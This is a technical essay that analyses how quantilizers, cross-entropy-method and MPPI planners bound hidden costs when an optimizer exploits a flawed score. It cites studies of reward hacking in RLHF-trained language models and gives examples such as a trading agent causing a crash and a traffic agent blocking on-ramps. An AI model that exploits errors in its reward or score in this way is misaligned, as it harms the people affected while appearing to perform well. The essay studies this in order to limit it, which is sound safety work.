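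The proportional cross-entropy method is meant to weight samples by their scores instead of treating all elites alike. *Proportional Cross-Entropy Method on CartPole-v0*, a public implementation by domluna, gives the weight as (score − lowest)/(highest − lowest). But the code still keeps a top fraction by rank, and this rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the result is ordinary elite selection.

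Weighting plans in proportion to their scores solves the problem in the example. Plan A gets a weight of 0.5 on every run and B gets an average of 0.3, so in a large batch A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.625 after one round and to 0.735 after two. More generally, if a plan's expected score m is never negative, proportional weighting changes the average score from E[m] to E[m²]/E[m]. The new average is never lower, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The 2012 paper also proves that the expected score improves when selection is proportional to the score.

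Score-proportional weights weaken the cost bound. If a planner executes draw i with probability wᵢ, the counting argument gives a factor of N times the largest weight. Elite selection fixes that weight at 1/k, so the factor is N/k. With proportional weights, a fault that inflates one plan's score a thousandfold could give that plan nearly all the weight, which would raise the factor towards N.

A designer can instead run each plan several times and rank the plans by their average scores. With 25 runs of each plan in the example, B beats A only if at least 13 of B's runs are lucky, which has a probability of under 2 per cent. Only about four of the 50 elites are then B, and the expected score rises from 3 to about 4.8. The factor is still 10, because averaging changes only the selection rule. Averaging also requires 25 times as many simulations, which may take too long for a controller that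 must act forty times a second.

How much noisy ranking matters in practice depends on the task. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024), in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that rank samples with an improved version of MORE, a search algorithm that fits a model to the scores themselves. They name CEM as one of the simplest ranking methods. The new version of MORE roughly matched the best existing methods on standard benchmark functions and clearly outperformed the ranking methods on reinforcement learning tasks, where evaluations are often noisy. Hüttenrauch and Neumann also acknowledge that ranking makes an algorithm more robust. Weinstein and Littman (2013), however, used CEM as a replanning controller in *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains* and report near-optimal decisions in a small simulated domain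 and effective walking in several humanoid tasks. Noise does not ruin every CEM planner, but a low elite fraction combined with a few very erratic plans is a warning sign.

### Planners that do not draw at random

Step 1 of the derivation requires every draw to follow the base distribution. The CEM variant that Walker and colleagues introduced in 2025 does not meet this requirement, because its samples are precomputed and evenly spread. They choose the positions of N points to minimize a distance between the set and a standard Gaussian. At run time, the planner stretches and shifts the points to match its current mean and covariance.

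Reusing the same points in every round limited exploration and could make the planner settle too early, so Walker and colleagues tried three ways to vary them:

- The planner rotates the whole set at random before each round.
- It uses a different precomputed set in each round, with no randomness at all.
- It rotates the precomputed sets once at each control step and uses them for all rounds of that step.

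In the version without randomness, a given point is either in S or not, so the probability in step 1 is 0 or 1, whatever p(S) is. A tiny region around one of the points might have a base probability of one in a billion, but if that point is among the k elites, a planner that picks an elite at random executes it with probability 1/k. The region can be arbitrarily small, so no finite factor covers every case. This version, despite lacking such a bound, produced the smoothest controls on the test tasks at most sample sizes.

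Random rotation helps only partly. A rotated point can lie in any direction from the mean, but its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, stays the same. A set of 50 points therefore has at most 50 possible distances, and under a Gaussian the plans at exactly those distances have a total probability of zero. The counting argument gives a factor of N/k relative to the distribution that the rotated points follow, but showing that the Gaussian is safe does not establish that this distribution is safe.

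Spreading the points evenly still offers some protection against common kinds of harm. If the share of points in S exceeds p(S) by at most D, the chance of executing a plan in S is at most (N/k) × (p(S) + D). D may be small compared with p(S) when p(S) is one fifth, but it may not be when the harm is rare, because a single point in a set of 50 makes up 2 per cent of the set. Walker and colleagues tested sets of 20 to 300 points on plans of 30 steps, so each point had to represent a large part of the space.

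Even with the randomness restored, their planner would not have a factor of N/k. It executes the best sample, so with 300 samples and ten elites the factor for one round would be 300 instead of 30. It also runs three rounds, with a refit after each.

The sampling is simple to fix, because step 1 does not need the draws to be independent. The planner can spread N points evenly over a unit cube with one dimension for each number in the plan, then add the same random vector, drawn uniformly from the cube, to all of them. Any point that leaves the cube re-enters on the opposite side. Each point is then individually uniform over the cube, and the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution turns each coordinate into an exact Gaussian draw, which the planner can stretch and shift as before. The points remain evenly spread over the cube, and the N/k bound holds again for a single round in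 which the planner executes a random elite. Walker and colleagues did not test this scheme, so whether it would keep the smooth controls is unknown.

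## The view that a finite temperature gives comparable protection

A moderate temperature in MPPI protects roughly as well as a moderate q when scores lie close together or when extreme hidden costs are very rare. It protects less well when a rare plan is both very harmful and very well scored. The temperature keeps the selected distribution close to the base distribution, but MPPI has no cut-off and no ceiling on any plan's probability. The comparison is easiest for a planner that samples one plan using the MPPI weights and executes it, although MPPI itself executes an average.

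### The best score for a given KL divergence

The case for the view is that exponential weighting has an optimality property much like the quantilizer's. Each method solves a constrained problem:

- The quantilizer maximizes the expected score, subject to r(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every plan a.
- Exponential weighting maximizes the expected score, subject to KL(r ‖ p) ≤ d.

The quantilizer's limit applies to each plan separately, whereas the KL limit is one budget, d, for the whole distribution. To derive the best distribution within that budget, let M(a) = p(a) exp(s(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(score/λ) under the base distribution, and choose λ so that KL(M ‖ p) = d. Taking logarithms gives s(a) = λ ln[M(a)/p(a)] + λ ln Z. Averaging this under any distribution r gives

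E_r[s] = λ × [KL(r ‖ p) − KL(r ‖ M) + ln Z].

For r = M, the right side is λ × (d + ln Z). For any other r within the budget, the first term is at most d and the second subtracts a positive amount, so the expected score is lower. Williams and colleagues proved the version that penalizes the KL divergence with weight λ instead of limiting it.

Exponential weighting also depends on how much the scores differ. If all plans score between 7.0 and 7.2 and λ is 2, it makes a plan at most about 11 per cent more likely than under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer would make the top tenth of plans ten times as likely, even though the small difference in scores may be an error in the model.

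### Scores with a limited range

If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, MPPI's maximum density ratio is at most exp(R/λ), because a plan's density ratio is exp(s(a)/λ)/Z and Z is at least exp(lowest score/λ). By the cost bound, the expected hidden cost is at most exp(R/λ) times that of the base distribution. To guarantee a factor of at most 10, the designer needs λ to be at least R/ln 10, or about 0.43 × R.

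That temperature is conservative. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, it is 4.34, and the maximum density ratio is only 2.6. The expected score is 6.8, compared with 9.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 5 for imitation. A designer who knew how the scores were spread could lower λ to 1, which gives a maximum ratio of 10 and an expected score of 9.0. But at λ = 1, the limit that holds for any distribution of scores in this range is exp(10), or about 22,000.

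A tighter limit depends on how many plans score almost as well as the best one. Suppose a fraction q of the base probability lies within λ of the top score. These plans alone make Z at least q × exp(top score/λ)/2.72, so the maximum density ratio is at most 2.72/q. With evenly spread scores and λ = 1, that limit is 27. MPPI therefore gives nearly as much protection as a quantilizer when many plans score close to the best one, but a plan that scores far above all the others is still a danger.

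### One harmful plan in a million

MIRI gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million plans from its base distribution makes money by causing a crash, with a hidden cost of one million, and all other plans are harmless. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is 1, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10.

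The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30, because every plan it can pick is ten times as likely as before. (KL divergences computed with natural logarithms are in units called nats.) Another distribution can have the same KL divergence and give the crash plan a probability of 20 per cent:

0.203 × ln(0.203/0.000001) + 0.797 × ln 0.797 = 2.30.

This distribution has an expected hidden cost of about 203,000. Exponential weighting produces it if the other plans all score the same and the crash plan outscores them by about 12.45λ. The table shows other score gaps.

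| Lead of the crash plan | Its probability under exponential weighting | KL divergence | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5λ | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 148 |
| 10λ | 2.2% | 0.19 | 21,600 |
| 12.45λ | 20% | 2.30 | 203,000 |
| 15λ | 77% | 10.0 | 766,000 |

With a lead of 10λ, the KL divergence is less than a tenth of the quantilizer's, but the expected hidden cost is more than 2,000 times the quantilizer's limit. A lead this large is plausible if the plan exploits a flaw in the score, because the size of the error does not depend on the temperature.

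These figures assume a very large batch. A planner that draws 1,200 plans, like the one on Williams and colleagues' car, would draw the crash plan in only 0.12 per cent of its batches. When it did, a lead of 12.45λ would give that plan more than 99 per cent of the weight. The expected hidden cost would be about 1,200, which is still 120 times the quantilizer's limit. With a million samples it would be about 173,000. In this example the small batch provides most of the protection, and faster hardware would remove that protection by allowing larger batches.

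### The same KL divergence on a bell curve

The difference does not depend on a single unusual plan. Suppose the scores of plans from the base distribution follow a standard normal distribution. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected score of 1.755. Exponential weighting shifts the score distribution to a mean of 1/λ without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2λ²). At λ = 0.466, the KL divergence equals the quantilizer's, 2.30, and the expected score is 2.15.

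However, the density ratio of a plan with score x is exp(2.15x − 2.30), which grows without limit. It reaches 10 at the new mean, so half of the plans that the planner executes have a higher density ratio than the quantilizer allows. Plans that score above 4 make up 0.003 per cent of the base distribution. The quantilizer picks one 0.03 per cent of the time, and exponential weighting picks one 3.2 per cent of the time. Exponential weighting gains 0.4 in expected score over the quantilizer, but it picks plans from this region a hundred times as often, and the designer has almost no experience of what those plans do.

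### What a limit on the KL divergence guarantees

A limit on the KL divergence does bound the expected hidden cost if the designer knows enough about the base distribution. Put the hidden cost c in place of the score in the identity above, write t for 1/λ, and drop the term that is subtracted. For every positive t,

E_r[c] ≤ (1/t) × [KL(r ‖ p) + ln E_p[exp(t × c)]].

Williams and colleagues use the same inequality, with the planner's own cost, to derive MPPI. The bound is useful only if the average of exp(t × c) under the base distribution is finite for some t. Distributions with this property are called light-tailed, and the others heavy-tailed. If hidden costs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a KL divergence of 2.30 limits the expected hidden cost to 4.9, compared with 10 from the density ratio alone. But the designer has to know the shape of the tail to calculate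 this limit, whereas the quantilizer's bound requires only the average. In the crash example, the average of exp(t × c) is finite, but even the best choice of t gives a limit of 203,000.

No such limit exists for heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from a heavy-tailed base distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction slightly raises the probability of the far tail. For example, suppose a hidden cost exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Its average is 2, so its average under a 0.1-quantilizer cannot exceed 20. Raising the probability of a cost above one million from one in a trillion to one in 20,000 increases the average to about 102, with a KL divergence of only 0.0008. Raising the probability of a cost above one billion to one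 in 20 million gives the same average with a KL divergence of about one millionth.

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well with a learned reward model while a penalty on the KL divergence keeps it close to the original model. They split the reward into true utility and error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn enormous reward at almost no KL divergence but have no more true utility than the original model. If error and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true utility of the best policy without limit.

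Their results also show that a very selective quantilizer can gain nothing over its base distribution. They considered an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's true utility falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because most outcomes above a high threshold have large errors rather than high utility. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds at every fixed q, but it limits harm and does not guarantee any benefit.

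Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for text, using random token sequences, text from a chat model and a search for inputs with extreme rewards. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The search also found no input that would raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. Using its best input 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues do not expect errors and utility to be independent in practice. A robot's hidden costs may also have very different tails from a language model's rewards.

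A designer can also bound the score, which restores the exp(R/λ) limit. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

### Penalizing the density ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence lies between the two measures. It is the average of the density ratio under the new distribution, minus 1:

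χ²(r ‖ p) = Σ r(a) × [r(a)/p(a)] − 1.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a very unlikely plan ten times as likely adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is based on the average of the ratio itself, which increases tenfold for that plan. In the crash example, a distribution with the same chi-squared divergence as the 0.1-quantilizer, which is 9, could give the crash plan a probability of at most 0.3 per cent, for an expected hidden cost of about 3,000. The expected hidden cost could reach 10 for a distribution with the same maximum density ratio as the quantilizer, and 203,000 for one with the same KL divergence.

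Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to bound the true value of an agent that optimizes a flawed score. They assume that score and true value have a positive correlation ρ under the base distribution. Measured in standard deviations under that distribution, their bound is

gain in true value ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

For the bell curve, the bound guarantees that the 0.1-quantilizer gains true value if the correlation ρ is above 0.81. Exponential weighting at the same KL divergence has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and needs ρ above 0.97. The gap is much smaller if the designer tunes both methods for the best guarantee. At ρ = 0.9, the best quantilizer (q of about 0.2) guarantees a gain of 0.59, while the best temperature (about 0.95) guarantees 0.48. This supports the view that a well-chosen temperature gives comparable protection,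 but the calculation relies on knowing ρ and the distribution of scores.

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues also provide some support for KL penalties. They trained agents on flawed scores in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model and a small gridworld. Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. The traffic agent learned to block on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could drive faster. The best chi-squared penalty beat the best KL penalty in four settings and did worse in the pandemic one. In traffic control, the true reward was −1,150 with the chi-squared penalty and −1,250 with the KL penalty, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 without any penalty. These results are for the best penalty strength of each type, which a designer may not find without observing the true reward.

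Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimized for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the score. The solution again contains a chi-squared penalty, reduced by the square of the expected score. Their bound is slightly tighter, guaranteeing a gain of 0.52 instead of 0.50 for the 0.1-quantilizer on the bell curve with ρ = 0.9. They report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method does. The guarantee covers only actions that the base policy sometimes takes, because a correlation under the base policy does not limit the harm from other actions.

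The planners that Wang and colleagues placed between MPPI and CEM use a Tsallis divergence with a parameter r. At r = 2 it equals the chi-squared divergence, and a plan's weight falls linearly as its cost approaches the threshold. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on the divergence bounds the expected hidden cost c if the average of c^(r/(r−1)) under the base distribution is finite and known. At r = 2 this is the average squared cost. At r = 11 the power is only 1.1, close to the plain average that suffices for a quantilizer, while at r = 1.1 it is 11, so extreme costs dominate the average. Since r increases from MPPI towards CEM, planners closer to CEM require the designer to know less about rare disasters.

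### Changing the units of the score

A quantilizer's q has no units, but λ has the same units as the score, so multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. In the earlier example with ten steering plans, this rescaling would raise plan A's weight from 0.433 to 0.993 and move the executed angle from 9.3 to 12.0 degrees. The quantilizer would behave as before because it uses only the ranking.

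The effective temperature can also change without a deliberate rescaling. Scores usually add up over the steps of a plan, so a longer horizon tends to widen the differences between plans. A new penalty term can do the same. The differences also vary while the machine is running. On a straight, a car may have hundreds of plans with almost equal scores, and a fixed λ then gives something close to imitation. In a tight bend, one plan may stand out, and the same λ gives something close to maximization.

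The planner can rescale each batch so that its highest and lowest scores differ by a fixed R. The sum of the N exponentials is at least N × exp(lowest score/λ), so no weight exceeds exp(R/λ)/N. By the counting argument for batches, the cost factor is then at most exp(R/λ), whatever the original units. However, one very low score can shrink the differences between the others. If nine plans score between 0 and 10 and the tenth scores −1,000, the nine better plans fall within 1 per cent of the range and get almost equal weights. Wang and colleagues recommend setting their threshold through an elite fraction, which also adjusts it to the scale of the costs.

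### Capping the weights

A direct repair is to cap every weight at some value w. The counting argument gives a cost factor of N times the largest weight, so a planner that executes one plan, drawn at random with the capped weights, has a factor of at most N × w. The cap must be at least 1/N because the weights must sum to 1, and the designer must set both the cap and the batch size in advance.

To apply the cap, the planner computes the usual MPPI weights and reduces any weight above w to w. It then shares the surplus among the other plans in proportion to their weights, and repeats this if another plan now exceeds the cap. In the steering example with w = 1/3, A's weight falls from 0.433 to 0.333 and B's rises from 0.263 to 0.309. The cost factor is 10/3, and the expected score falls from 8.6 to 8.4. Choosing at random among the three elites has the same cost factor and an expected score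 of 9.0. Raising the temperature until A's weight is one third also gives that factor, but it lowers the expected score to 7.9 because it makes all the other weights more equal too.

As λ approaches zero, the capped planner becomes elite selection, because weight above the cap w passes to the next best plan until the top 1/w plans have weight w each. A higher temperature keeps the planner closer to the base distribution when scores are nearly equal, but lowers the expected score somewhat. The cap's guarantee holds at every temperature. For the trading program with 1,200 samples, a cap of 1/120 would reduce the expected hidden cost from about 1,200 to just under 10, however far the crash plan outscored the rest.

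## Whether the planner executes a sampled plan or an average

The N/k bound and the cap on MPPI's weights both assume that the planner executes one of the plans it drew, but MPPI and standard CEM execute an average of those plans. An average can be a plan that the base distribution almost never produces, and then neither bound limits its hidden cost. The bounds still hold for an average if the hidden cost is convex. The costs of wear and energy use are often convex, but the cost of collisions is not.

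### What common planners execute

MPPI executes an average because it fits a Gaussian to the selected distribution and uses the mean as its command. Williams and colleagues interpret the Gaussian as the spread in how a car responds to a command. They assume that the steering and throttle never follow a command exactly, so what the car does is a random draw centred on the command.

Pinneri and colleagues object to executing the mean in CEM because the planner has never scored it. iCEM executes the best elite instead, but it adds the mean to the batch in the last round, so it still executes the mean if the mean scores best. Adding the mean in every round made performance worse, presumably because the sampling spread then shrank too quickly. The CEM planner in the *cross_entropy* module of prt-rl, a reinforcement learning library, also executes the first action of the best-scoring elite. By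 default, it draws 100 plans per round and keeps ten as elites.

For a single round with those numbers, the cost factor is 100, compared with 10 for a random elite. If the planner executes the mean, no factor holds for every hidden cost. This is also true when iCEM executes the mean because it scored best among the samples it was added to.

### An obstacle between two safe routes

Suppose a base distribution imitates drivers who pass an obstacle on either side equally often. The obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, and the drivers' sideways positions cluster around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The planner draws 100 plans and keeps the ten with the best scores, called elites. The score ignores the obstacle and depends only on things unrelated to sideways position, such as speed, so each elite is equally likely to pass on either side.

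| Executed plan | Limit from counting draws | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the base distribution | – | 3 in ten million |
| Random elite | 29 in ten million | 3 in ten million |
| Best elite | 287 in ten million | 3 in ten million |
| Average of the ten elites | none | 89% |

A single draw collides only if it falls five standard deviations from its route. The average collides whenever the elites are split 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3, because it then lies within about 0.4 of the centre. It usually misses the obstacle when at least eight elites are on the same side, which happens 11 per cent of the time.

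The proof of the N/k bound assumes that a planner can keep a harmful plan only if it has drawn one. Here the batch almost never contains a colliding plan, but the planner creates one by averaging. If the base distribution never produced a collision, the average would lie outside its support, where no bound exists.

Keeping more elites lowers N/k but makes the average plan more likely to collide. With 50 elites, a planner that executes the average collides more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In MPPI, the average lands on the obstacle when each side has between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. A low temperature makes this less likely because one plan gets most of the weight, but lowering the temperature also raises the cost factor towards N. Even so, a planner that executed the best of 1,200 samples would collide at most about once in 3,000 times.

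The actuator noise that Williams and colleagues assume does little to make executing the average safer. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the executed position lowers the chance of a collision only from 89 to 87 per cent, because the noise is centred on the average.

Averaging can also cause problems when the base distribution has a single peak. Suppose a plan consists of 30 numbers, each with independent Gaussian noise, and the planner averages ten draws without any selection. The average has the same centre as the base distribution, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √10 in each dimension. Its density at the centre is therefore 10^(30/2) = 10¹⁵ times the base density. If the plan moves a hot-air tool over a surface, the wobble in every sampled plan keeps the tool from heating one spot for long, but the average could hold it nearly still.

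### When the bound survives averaging

A hidden cost c is convex if, on the straight line between any two plans, the cost never rises above the line that joins their two costs. Jensen's inequality extends this to any weighted average, so the average plan costs no more than the plans do on average. This is enough to derive a bound for planners that average. Let a₁ to a_N be independent draws from the base distribution, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1 and never exceed w. Then

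c(Σ wᵢ aᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ c(aᵢ) ≤ w × Σ c(aᵢ).

The first step uses Jensen's inequality. The second repeats the counting argument, which shows that the cost factor is at most N × w. For a single round of CEM, w is 1/k, so the factor is N/k, the same as for a random elite. For MPPI, the factor is N times the cap on the weights. If the scores in a batch differ by at most R, the factor is at most exp(R/λ).

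Many costs of effort are convex. Suppose steering causes wear in proportion to the square of the angle. In the earlier example with ten steering plans, the three elites steer 12, 8 and 7 degrees, and the average of their squares is 85.7. CEM executes their mean, 9 degrees, whose square is 81, so it causes less wear than the elites would on average. Energy use that grows with the square of the commands is also convex, as is the distance between a plan and a reference plan.

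Distance from a reference position may not be convex in the plan, because the position can depend nonlinearly on the commands. A car that steers left through a full circle returns to its starting point, and so does one that steers right. The average of the two plans goes straight ahead and ends up one circumference away. If the dynamics are linear, a cost that is convex in the position is also convex in the plan, so this cannot happen.

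A cost function that jumps at a threshold is not convex. Suppose harm occurs whenever a vehicle goes faster than 30 km/h, and that nine elite plans set the speed to 28 km/h and one sets it to 60. Executing a random elite plan breaks the limit one time in ten, while executing the average of the ten, 31.2 km/h, always breaks it.

A weaker bound still holds for limits like this one. The average of plans that stay below 30 km/h also stays below 30 km/h, so the average can be harmful only if at least one plan in the batch is harmful. The probability of harm is therefore at most N times the base probability, instead of N/k times, whatever weights the planner uses. This bound does not hold for collisions when the obstacle lies between two safe routes, because the average of the routes can run into it.

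### Averaging within groups of similar plans

Control engineers know the problem from obstacles that the score does include. *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (Patrick and Bakolas, 2024) addresses it by sorting MPPI's samples into groups before averaging. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, puts samples in the same group if a chain of short steps connects them. It compares the controls and the costs, so an abrupt change in cost also separates groups. The planner computes the MPPI average within each group, scores these averages and executes the one with the lowest cost.

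They tested the method in 1,000 random simulated environments with fixed obstacles, using 500 samples per decision.

| Simulated noise | Collisions with ordinary MPPI | Collisions with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 |
| In the controls | 59 | 26 |
| In the controls and the motion | 48 | 37 |

With counts this small, only the drop from 59 to 26 is clearly too large to be chance. Grouping added 3 to 5 milliseconds to a computation that took 190 to 355. The collision rates are far below the 89 per cent in the example, partly because these planners' scores account for obstacles and the planners replan as they approach them.

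Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, replaced MPPI's single Gaussian with a mixture of two, so that one could follow the left route and the other the right. In simulations of a car among obstacles, with one update before each action, the planner rejected 56.1 per cent of sampled trajectories with one Gaussian and 50.9 per cent with two. With five updates the mixture had no advantage, with 46.1 per cent rejected against 45.7 for the single Gaussian. These figures count rejected samples, not collisions. The mixture also helped in a further test, where the obstacle grew after both planners had begun to favour the right-hand route. The mixture still had some weight on the left and switched, while the single Gaussian stayed on the right.

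Several other planners also keep good routes apart:

- *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) adapts CEM. The planner discards samples that violate constraints, groups the rest by the paths they follow, and then selects elites and refits a Gaussian within each group.
- *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) describes a planner that narrows its search to one group of good plans before it averages. It avoided obstacles that ordinary MPPI hit.
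- Aldrich and Jenkins (2025), in *Stein-based Optimization of Sampling Distributions in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, adjust MPPI's sampling distribution between steps so that it can represent several groups. They report that it does so better than other MPPI planners based on the same technique.

These methods use the score or known constraints to find bad plans, so they may not detect a hidden cost. Scoring the averages does not help in the example, because the score ignores the obstacle. Grouping can still help if the base distribution leaves a gap where the harm is. The drivers in the example avoid the middle, so a suitable clustering algorithm would separate left from right without any information about the obstacle. Gaussian noise around a straight path would leave no gap there. Patrick and Bakolas warn that holes can appear inside a group when plans have many dimensions,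 and advise keeping each group below 20 per cent of the samples.

Grouping also weakens the convexity condition. Suppose a planner sorts its k elites into groups, picks a group with probability proportional to its size, and executes that group's unweighted average. The hidden cost then needs to be convex only among plans between members of the same group. By Jensen's inequality, each group's average plan costs no more than its members do on average. Since groups are picked in proportion to their size, the planner's expected cost is at most the average cost of all k elites, so the factor is N/k again. If the planner always picks the best-scoring group instead, the factor is N/m, where m is the smallest group size it allows.

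### What executing a single sample costs

A planner can avoid the problem by executing one of its samples, but that sample is usually rougher than the average. A single elite plan has √10, or about 3.2, times as much random jitter as the average of ten independent plans. Even MPPI's average can chatter noticeably, and Williams and colleagues smooth it by fitting short polynomial curves to the sequence of commands.

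Smoothing a plan after selection produces a plan the planner never sampled, so the counting argument no longer applies. The planner can keep the N/k bound if it smooths every plan before scoring and then executes a random elite unchanged. The base distribution is then the distribution of smoothed plans, which the designer has to show is safe. The prt-rl planner can optionally smooth its samples this way. iCEM gets a similar effect from noise that is correlated over time, which makes neighbouring actions in each plan similar.

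A randomly chosen elite may also score worse than the mean of the elites. Suppose a plan's score falls with the square of its distance from an ideal steering angle of 10 degrees. Elites at 12, 8 and 7 degrees have an average squared error of 5.67, while their mean of 9 degrees has a squared error of 1. The difference, 4.67, is the variance of the elites. In a plan with many steps, the variances at each step add up. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the score, and it is much of the reason averaging is appealing. But the hidden cost need not be convex even when the score is concave.

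Pinneri and colleagues found that executing the mean can help in tasks that need clean movements, such as handling objects, so iCEM includes the mean among the plans it compares. Executing the best sample was still one of the more useful changes in their tests, though it helped less than correlated noise and reusing earlier elites. With 300 sampled plans per step, iCEM moved a box to its target in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 64 per cent for a CEM planner that executed the mean. This difference reflects all of iCEM's changes together.

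Random choice has another drawback when there are two good routes. In the obstacle example, a planner that picked a new elite at every step would change sides about half the time, and the car would swerve. The planner in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), which does not use sampling, avoids such switching. It solves a separate problem for each combination of passing sides, so two obstacles give four problems. It then keeps its previous combination if that combination's cost differs from the lowest cost by no more than 20 per cent of the mean of the two. A sampling planner could likewise pick a side at random once, then choose only among elites on that side until the car has passed the obstacle.

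## Whether the sampling distribution is refitted

Standard CEM fits a new Gaussian to its elites and samples from it, often repeating this several times before the machine acts. MPPI can also run several updates on the same planning problem. One view is that such a planner is a maximizer, because although its first round resembles a quantilizer, each further round pulls the samples closer to the best plan. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* supports part of this view by treating CEM as maximization over the parameters of a distribution instead of over plans. Pinneri and colleagues write that using CEM to optimize trajectories "detaches it from its original purpose", which was to estimate a probability distribution.

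Each round of refitting weakens the cost bound. Repeated refitting doesn't always lead the planner to the best plan, because the fitted Gaussian can shrink almost to a point before reaching it. The derivations below cover a single planning call, before the planner carries anything over to the next time step.

### Selecting the top fraction again and again

Suppose a planner selects exactly, without fitting a Gaussian. It keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, then the top fraction q of those survivors, and so on for T rounds. After one round, each surviving plan has 1/q times its base probability. After two rounds, the survivors have a total base probability of q², and each has 1/q² times its base probability. Because the ranking never changes, T rounds leave the top q^T of the base distribution. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a single quantilizer with the fraction q^T,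 and the cost factor is (1/q)^T.

Three rounds at q = 0.1 allow the expected hidden cost to reach 1,000 times its value under the base distribution. For the delivery robot, that value is $2, so the limit is $2,000, which is the cost when every plan scratches a car. To limit the total factor to 10 over three rounds, a designer must keep 46 per cent of the plans each time, which gives the same distribution as one round at 10 per cent.

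Exponential weights also compound. Weighting plans by exp(score/λ) T times is the same as weighting them once by exp(T × score/λ), so T rounds at temperature λ are equivalent to one round at temperature λ/T. If the scores differ by at most R, T rounds raise the limit on the cost factor from exp(R/λ) to exp(T × R/λ).

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, a post about improving question-answering systems by repeated quantilization, reaches the same conclusion about risk. In its proposal, the systems chosen in one round supply both the base distribution and the score for the next. The post suggests that if each round made the score much better at recognizing catastrophes, the risk added per round could shrink fast enough to keep the total small, but it does not show that this would happen. It cannot happen in CEM or MPPI, because they rank plans by the same score in every round, and that score gets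 no better at detecting hidden costs.

Planners refit mainly to save samples. A planner that draws only from the base distribution needs about a thousand draws to find one plan in the top thousandth. In *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) proved a bound on MPPI's sampling error in which the number of samples required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the selected distribution from the base. For a quantilizer that sum is exactly 1/q, or 1,000 for the top thousandth. A Gaussian fitted to the elites produces good plans more often than the base distribution does, so the planner wastes fewer draws.

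### What a refitted Gaussian does

The effect of refitting is easiest to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the base distribution is a standard normal, the score of a plan x is x itself, q is 0.1 and the batch is very large. The elites are the draws above 1.28, which have a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.411, and the planner fits a Gaussian to them. The next round is a scaled copy of the first, so every round moves the mean up by 1.755 current standard deviations and multiplies the standard deviation by 0.411.

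For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s below 1, setting the derivative of the log density ratio to zero shows that the ratio to the base peaks at x = m/(1 − s²). Its value there is

maximum density ratio = (1/s) × exp( m² / (2(1 − s²)) ).

| Rounds | Mean, exact selection | Maximum density ratio, exact selection | Mean, refitted Gaussian | Standard deviation, refitted Gaussian | Maximum density ratio, refitted Gaussian |
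|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.755 | 10 | 1.755 | 0.411 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 2.665 | 100 | 2.477 | 0.169 | 139 |
| 3 | 3.367 | 1,000 | 2.774 | 0.070 | 686 |
| 5 | 4.479 | 100,000 | 2.946 | 0.012 | about 6,500 |

Fitting the Gaussian raises the ratio from 10 to 15.5 in the first round, because the Gaussian has a different shape from the distribution of elites. It puts about one draw in eight below the cut-off, where there are no elites, and puts more probability around 2.1 than the elites do. From the third round on, the ratio is lower than under exact selection, but it still has no upper limit. The mean settles while the spread keeps shrinking, so the ratio eventually grows by a factor of about 2.4 per round.

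The mean converges to 1.755/(1 − 0.411), or 2.98, and the planner stops there even though plans at 4 or 5 score higher. About one base draw in 700 exceeds 2.98. Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, expects the covariance to shrink over the rounds and describes the result as a solution with higher confidence. Here that confidence is misplaced, because the score would keep rising past 2.98.

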